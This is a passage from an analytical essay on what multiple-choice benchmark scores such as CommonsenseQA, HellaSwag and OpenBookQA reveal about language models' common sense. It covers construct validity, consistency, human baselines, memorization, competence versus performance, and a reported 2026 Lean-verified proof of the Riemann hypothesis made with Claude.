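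Only some of the lost points came from luck, although the name "elimination credit" suggests that they were all undeserved. If Qwen2.5-7B knew some of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, its multiple-choice score would imply that it knew 61%, and pooling would lower its score by 8 points, a third of the actual drop. Much of the remainder probably came from partial knowledge. Someone who remembers enough of a passage to rule out three wrong options, but not 19, has still understood part of it.

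Some questions also have a second good answer in the pool. Three models looked for such cases, and at least two of them agreed on 7.5% of the questions. That is more than enough to explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's three-point loss, but not a 24-point loss. Regrouping the questions also changed scores by about three points. Pooling is therefore good evidence that the weaker models relied on having only a few options, but much weaker evidence that the strongest one did.

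Eltahir and colleagues also tested pooling on RACE, a set of reading exams, and on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and four other sets. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points on RACE, 1 on MMLU-Pro and 8 on GPQA. The models answered with little or no written reasoning, so they might lose less in normal use.

They did not test CommonsenseQA or OpenBookQA. CommonsenseQA already does some of this pooling, because each question's distractors include the answers to two related questions. Pooling the options from all three questions would give about nine, and might even make the questions easier, since a model could rule out any answer it had already used.

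### Does consistency come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become consistent on a task as they master it. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six sets, ranging from judging film reviews to GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 versions, combining two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, three levels of random noise and two settings for how much the model's output varies. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

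Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the film reviews, the models all scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. High accuracy didn't guarantee this consistency, because a model that is right 97% of the time could still change its answer on as many as 72% of the questions if it got just one of the 24 versions of each of those questions wrong (24 × 3%).

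Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. High consistency doesn't always indicate ability. The study also uses an existing test of questions about tables, which measures consistency by how little a model's score on each question varies. On one part of that test, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest consistency, because failing every time counts as consistent.

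Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could spend less effort measuring consistency, since it is likely to improve along with accuracy. Their results support this only for changes to the prompt, because the wording of the questions stayed the same. They also argue that contamination is unlikely to explain consistency across 24 versions, but a model that had memorized a question could give the same answer in all of them.

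HellaSwag-Pro rewrites the questions themselves, with mixed results. Models did well on restated questions, which fits the idea that consistency comes with mastery. But across all seven kinds of rewrite, more capable models did not always lose less accuracy. On the English questions, Llama 3 8B fell from 66.3% to 40.2% and Llama 3 70B fell from 72.5% to 41.3%, so the larger model's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 1.1.

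## What a human-level score can be evidence of

Llama 3 70B scored far lower on the rewritten HellaSwag questions than on the originals, and people can reasonably disagree about which score better reflects its common sense. Anyone who trusts the higher one is relying on an argument that researchers seldom write out:

1. Answering the questions correctly requires common sense.
2. People who answer them correctly do so by using their common sense.
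3. The model answers as many correctly as people do.
4. Therefore, the model has common sense.

Models can memorize answers, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC right without seeing the questions, so premise 1 is not strictly true. If it were, any model with a high score would have common sense, and the argument would hardly need the comparison with people. The argument therefore relies on an analogy: people reach a certain score by using common sense, and the model reaches the same score, so the model probably uses common sense too.

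If we infer that a system understands because it answers as a person would, we need to defend that inference. In *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis*, Lenci (2023) describes telling ChatGPT that John had invited Mary to the cinema and that she had replied, "Tomorrow, you have an exam". ChatGPT explained that she was suggesting he study instead. We would credit a person who gave that answer with understanding hints, and Lenci describes how natural it feels to do the same for ChatGPT. But he points out that people also have to understand a text to translate it, and nobody concludes that Google Translate understands what it translates. This comparison won't persuade someone who thinks translation programs do understand a little.

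Experiments that hide or rewrite the questions and searches for leaked questions mostly challenge premise 1. Weak human baselines and faulty answer keys affect premise 3. Researchers have examined premise 2 less closely, although people take shortcuts too. In the OpenBookQA question about heat, a hurried worker could have picked the steel spoon because the other options were all soft. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a machine might reach the same answers in a completely different way.

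### Construct validity

Premise 1 concerns what psychologists call construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. It has several parts, including these:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | What would count against CommonsenseQA |
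|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a test of the ability | Questions unrelated to everyday life |
| Content | The questions cover every important part of the ability | Nearly half of the questions being about where things are |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | High-scoring models that give foolish everyday advice |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same ability | High-scoring models that do badly on Social IQa |
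| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other abilities | Scores that follow algebra scores just as closely |

The fault in the content row is real, while the others are hypothetical.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

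Bean and colleagues also note that commonsense tests make it hard to separate reasoning from knowledge. A model that gets the steel spoon question wrong might lack the fact that steel is a metal, or might have that fact but fail to connect it with heat. They recommend testing the knowledge separately.

When models' scores are high, it is harder to tell how well a test predicts performance on other tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares results on OpenBookQA with results on practical tasks, such as picking out names in a text, and reports that a good score on one doesn't reliably mean a good score on the others. Chance can weaken the correlation between such scores, especially when the models are close together. Suppose a group of models averages 95% on OpenBookQA's 500 questions, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point. Chance adds an error of about the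 same size (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.97 points). Even if true accuracy predicted practical success perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.72. A weak correlation among the best models is therefore poor evidence that the test never measured anything useful.

Combining many tests might help. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics test, and that the errors of separate tests should largely cancel out. This works only for errors that the tests don't share. If each of k tests has a typical error σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

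σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Averaging ten tests reduces the typical error by 68% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 26% if the correlation between errors is 0.5. Multiple-choice tests that anyone can download probably share much of their error, since the same leaks and elimination tricks can raise scores on all of them.

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so agreement between CommonsenseQA and Social IQa is weak evidence that both measure common sense. Agreement between the two tests among models of the same size would be more convincing. Psychologists often treat a score as an underlying ability multiplied by a weight, plus error. When Kearns applied this approach to language models, the dominant "ability" was largely a stand-in for size. Kearns's alternative, in which size influences several abilities that in turn influence scores, predicted results on unseen tests better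 than an existing method that condenses many test scores into a few numbers and predicts from those.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does when asked to show that knowledge (performance). A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface.

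Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is better evidence of a limit in his language ability than his failure to speak.

The distinction applies to the human baselines too. A worker who chose "waterfall" as the place to watch falling water without getting wet probably knows that people can get wet at waterfalls, but may have read only half the question.

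*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that AI researchers readily suspect a model of succeeding on a test without the ability being tested, but seldom consider that a model might fail despite having that ability. One of its examples is a WinoGrande question about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". An experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing before answering, preferred "jars" at first but switched to "glow sticks", the right answer, after more repetitions. This is a single question with two options, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often such failures happen.

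People and models may also take a test under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people handled the grammar of deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The study gave people instructions, practice and feedback without giving the models any of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

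Taken too far, the distinction could protect any opinion, since a believer can blame every failure on the prompt and a sceptic can attribute every success to a shortcut. Both explanations need to be tested by changing the suspected cause. A better prompt should raise the score if the original prompt caused the failure, and removing a shortcut should lower the score if the model relied on it.

A shortcut doesn't always count against a model. BERT often judged that one sentence followed from another merely because both used the same words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that how much this matters depends on what is being claimed about BERT. The shortcut may be part of a limited but real skill at sorting a particular kind of sentence pair, but BERT's failures on other pairs matter much more if the claim is that it understands language.

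### Three positions

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argue that wide-ranging success is good evidence of intelligence, and they answer the title's question with "The evidence is clear". According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they look for three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test, as we do with people. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal olympiad performance, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In their view, the best models had reached the first two tiers by February 2026.

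Variety in tests matters because a single test is easy to memorize. The answer key to OpenBookQA's 500 test questions fits in 125 bytes, at two bits per question. No list of stored answers could cover ordinary conversation, new olympiad problems and practical reasoning. The tests also have to differ in more than subject. Burnell and colleagues recommend several tasks for each ability, in different formats and with unpublished questions, because quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores.

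Others believe that high scores mostly show how well a model fits a particular dataset. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) calls benchmark performance "highly unsuitable as a metric for generalisable competence", and Declerck and colleagues describe systems that are "right for the wrong reasons". One of their examples is BART, a language model that answered questions from memory. On the WebQuestions dataset, its accuracy was 76% on material it had seen in training, but below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there. This is strong evidence that its successes depended on overlap with the training questions, but weaker evidence about reasoning, since a model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned.

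*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes scores to a mix of memorization, real generalization and reliance on surface patterns. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong scores on established benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages, and blames this gap on the benchmarks' weak construct validity. It also argues that models do more than repeat patterns of words.

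Millière and Rathkopf take a third position, that a test of final answers can't show how a model reached them. They would count a model as competent at addition if it had learned a general method, even one people don't use, but not if it relied on a giant table of memorized sums. To tell these cases apart, they want researchers to study models' internal workings as well as their answers. In one such study, a small network had learned a general method for a type of arithmetic, but memorized answers still interfered with it.

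*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air friction and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with performance will favour LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks understanding depends on what is inside a system will favour EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time.

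New questions would help distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. If LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, it can't answer, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. EQUATION also works for the Moon if someone changes g. A varied enough test can therefore rule out a small table, but it can't show which of several general methods a model uses. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish the problem a system solves from the representations and processes it uses to solve it. Accuracy is direct evidence only about the problem it solves.

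The first two positions make different, testable predictions. If high scores reflect broad ability, they should mostly stay high when the questions, writers and format change. If they reflect fit to a dataset, they should fall sharply even when people find the new questions just as easy. The third position is compatible with either result, and whether it matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants reliable answers may not care how a model gets them, as long as the method still works on unfamiliar questions.

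### Asking a model to explain itself

Declerck and colleagues argue that a system should be able to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman, because people can explain theirs. In 2023 they considered this a serious obstacle for models. Current models readily produce explanations. In January 2023, ChatGPT could already explain to Lenci that John couldn't afford a 7,300-euro car because he had 10,300 euros and owed 4,725, which left 5,575.

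But a correct explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that models' explanations usually aren't faithful, and cite a study in which models gave contradictory explanations for the same input. They propose that a system should produce its explanation without knowing the answer in advance. Having a model write its reasoning first technically satisfies this condition, but the model may still have favoured one option from the start.

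People, like models, don't always explain their answers faithfully. Someone might choose "bridge" at a glance and think of a reason only when asked. CommonsenseQA's human baseline counts only the options people chose, so requiring explanations from models alone would be unfair. Many people would fail if the explanations had to be faithful, while nearly every current model would pass if they only had to be plausible.

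Explanations are still useful as additional answers to grade. If a model writes that steel is a metal and that metals conduct heat, it has produced both relevant facts, whether or not they led it to choose the spoon. Researchers can test whether they did by changing the options, as Balepur and colleagues did when they replaced the car engine in a science question with a gas stove. The same test works on people and doesn't require trusting the explanation.

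### What it can mean to score higher than people

A model can beat a human baseline for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply. Each would lead to a different result if researchers changed the comparison and repeated it.

| Reason for the lead | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| More knowledge | The lead shrinks when people can look up facts, but not when they merely recheck their answers |
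| Steadier attention | The lead shrinks when people recheck their answers without looking anything up |
| Better prediction of the answer key | The lead comes from questions with two good answers, and disappears when independent experts accept both |
| Weak baseline | The lead disappears when a larger or more suitable group answers the same questions under the same conditions |

A model that outscores people because it knows more has an advantage in competence. Steadier attention gives it an advantage in performance, which is useful even if the model knows no more than its user, because it doesn't tire. Predicting which of two good answers the key contains is of little use outside the test. A lead that comes from a weak human baseline isn't an advantage for the model, since a fairer comparison would remove the lead without any change in the model's answers.

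Asking the same people twice would help separate missing knowledge from inattention. Suppose someone misses 100 of 1,000 four-option questions and answers all 1,000 again a month later. If the errors were random lapses, the person would get only about 10 questions wrong both times. If the person didn't know the answers, that number would be about 75 if they guessed blindly and up to 100 if they firmly believed their wrong answers.

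KEAR scored half a point above humans on CommonsenseQA, but the human sample was so small that the lead may not exist. Researchers would need to establish that it does before trying to explain it. If the lead is real, it could come from more knowledge, since KEAR had access to a dictionary and ConceptNet, or from better prediction of the answer key, since KEAR had trained on questions by the same writers.

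### The same score from two kinds of model

Suppose a general model from 2026 scored 89.4% on CommonsenseQA, the same as KEAR. The two scores could still be evidence of different things, because the models could succeed without common sense in different ways. KEAR had learned from thousands of similar questions and could use ConceptNet to spot the odd option. A general model that hadn't trained on the set would have neither advantage.

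Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

odds after the score = odds before × P(score if it has the ability) / P(score if it doesn't).

The following probabilities are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose that KEAR and the general model would each reach 89.4% with probability 0.9 if they had common sense. Without it, the probability would be 0.3 for KEAR and 0.1 for the general model. If we gave each model a 0.5 probability of having common sense before seeing its score, the score would raise that probability to 0.75 for KEAR and 0.9 for the general model.

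Contamination could make the general model's score weaker evidence of common sense than KEAR's, because KEAR's training data is known. If there is a 50% chance that the general model had memorized the test, and memorizing it guarantees the score, then the probability of the score is 0.95 with common sense and 0.55 without it. The score then raises the probability that the model has common sense to only 63%.

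The ability a score measures also depends on the system tested. Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend specifying which system is supposed to understand what, and they distinguish a trained model from one that can use outside resources, such as a database. KEAR is of the second kind, so its score is evidence about its language models, database, dictionary and retrieved questions combined. It is weak evidence of how well DeBERTa, a language model inside KEAR, would do alone.

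Lenci contrasts older systems, each trained for one task, with models that acquire general knowledge from text and apply it to many tasks. KEAR falls between the two, since its language models had general training before they learned to answer CommonsenseQA's questions. Its score supports only a narrow claim about questions of this kind. People make much broader claims about general models, and those claims must rest mostly on other evidence. If a model already handles a wide range of everyday requests, a score of 89.4% on CommonsenseQA adds little to the evidence that it has common sense. A score of 60% would be more surprising, but a faulty prompt would be a more likely cause than a lack of common sense.

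### The Riemann hypothesis and everyday judgement

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps describe how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

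The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

Most objections to a high multiple-choice score don't apply to the proof. There were no options to eliminate and no answer key to memorize, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how well a group of paid workers performed. The result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only retrieve stored answers. At least in mathematics, it also seems to meet the highest tier that Chen, Belkin and colleagues describe.

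The checks don't show how much of the work was Claude's, so they are evidence about Alpöge and Claude together. They also don't require anyone to understand the proof, so mathematicians could be sure that it was right before they could explain it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. His draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

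Williams suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. One reason to take this seriously is that failed proofs do little harm when a proof checker can reject them. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the checker will identify it. No program can pick the one good seating plan out of 500, and the plans can't be tested in turn because the wedding happens only once.

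This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that models have poor everyday judgement. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) includes social and common-sense reasoning among the abilities that current benchmarks largely don't measure. Scores on different tasks also tend to rise together as models grow, so a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis probably has better everyday judgement than a much weaker model, though that doesn't show how it compares with a sensible adult.

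Planning a wedding would be a reasonable test. Researchers could give a model and several people the same budget, guest list and account of the family's quarrels, then ask the couple to judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. The couple might disagree, but unlike the writers of CommonsenseQA's questions, they would be judging plans for their own wedding.
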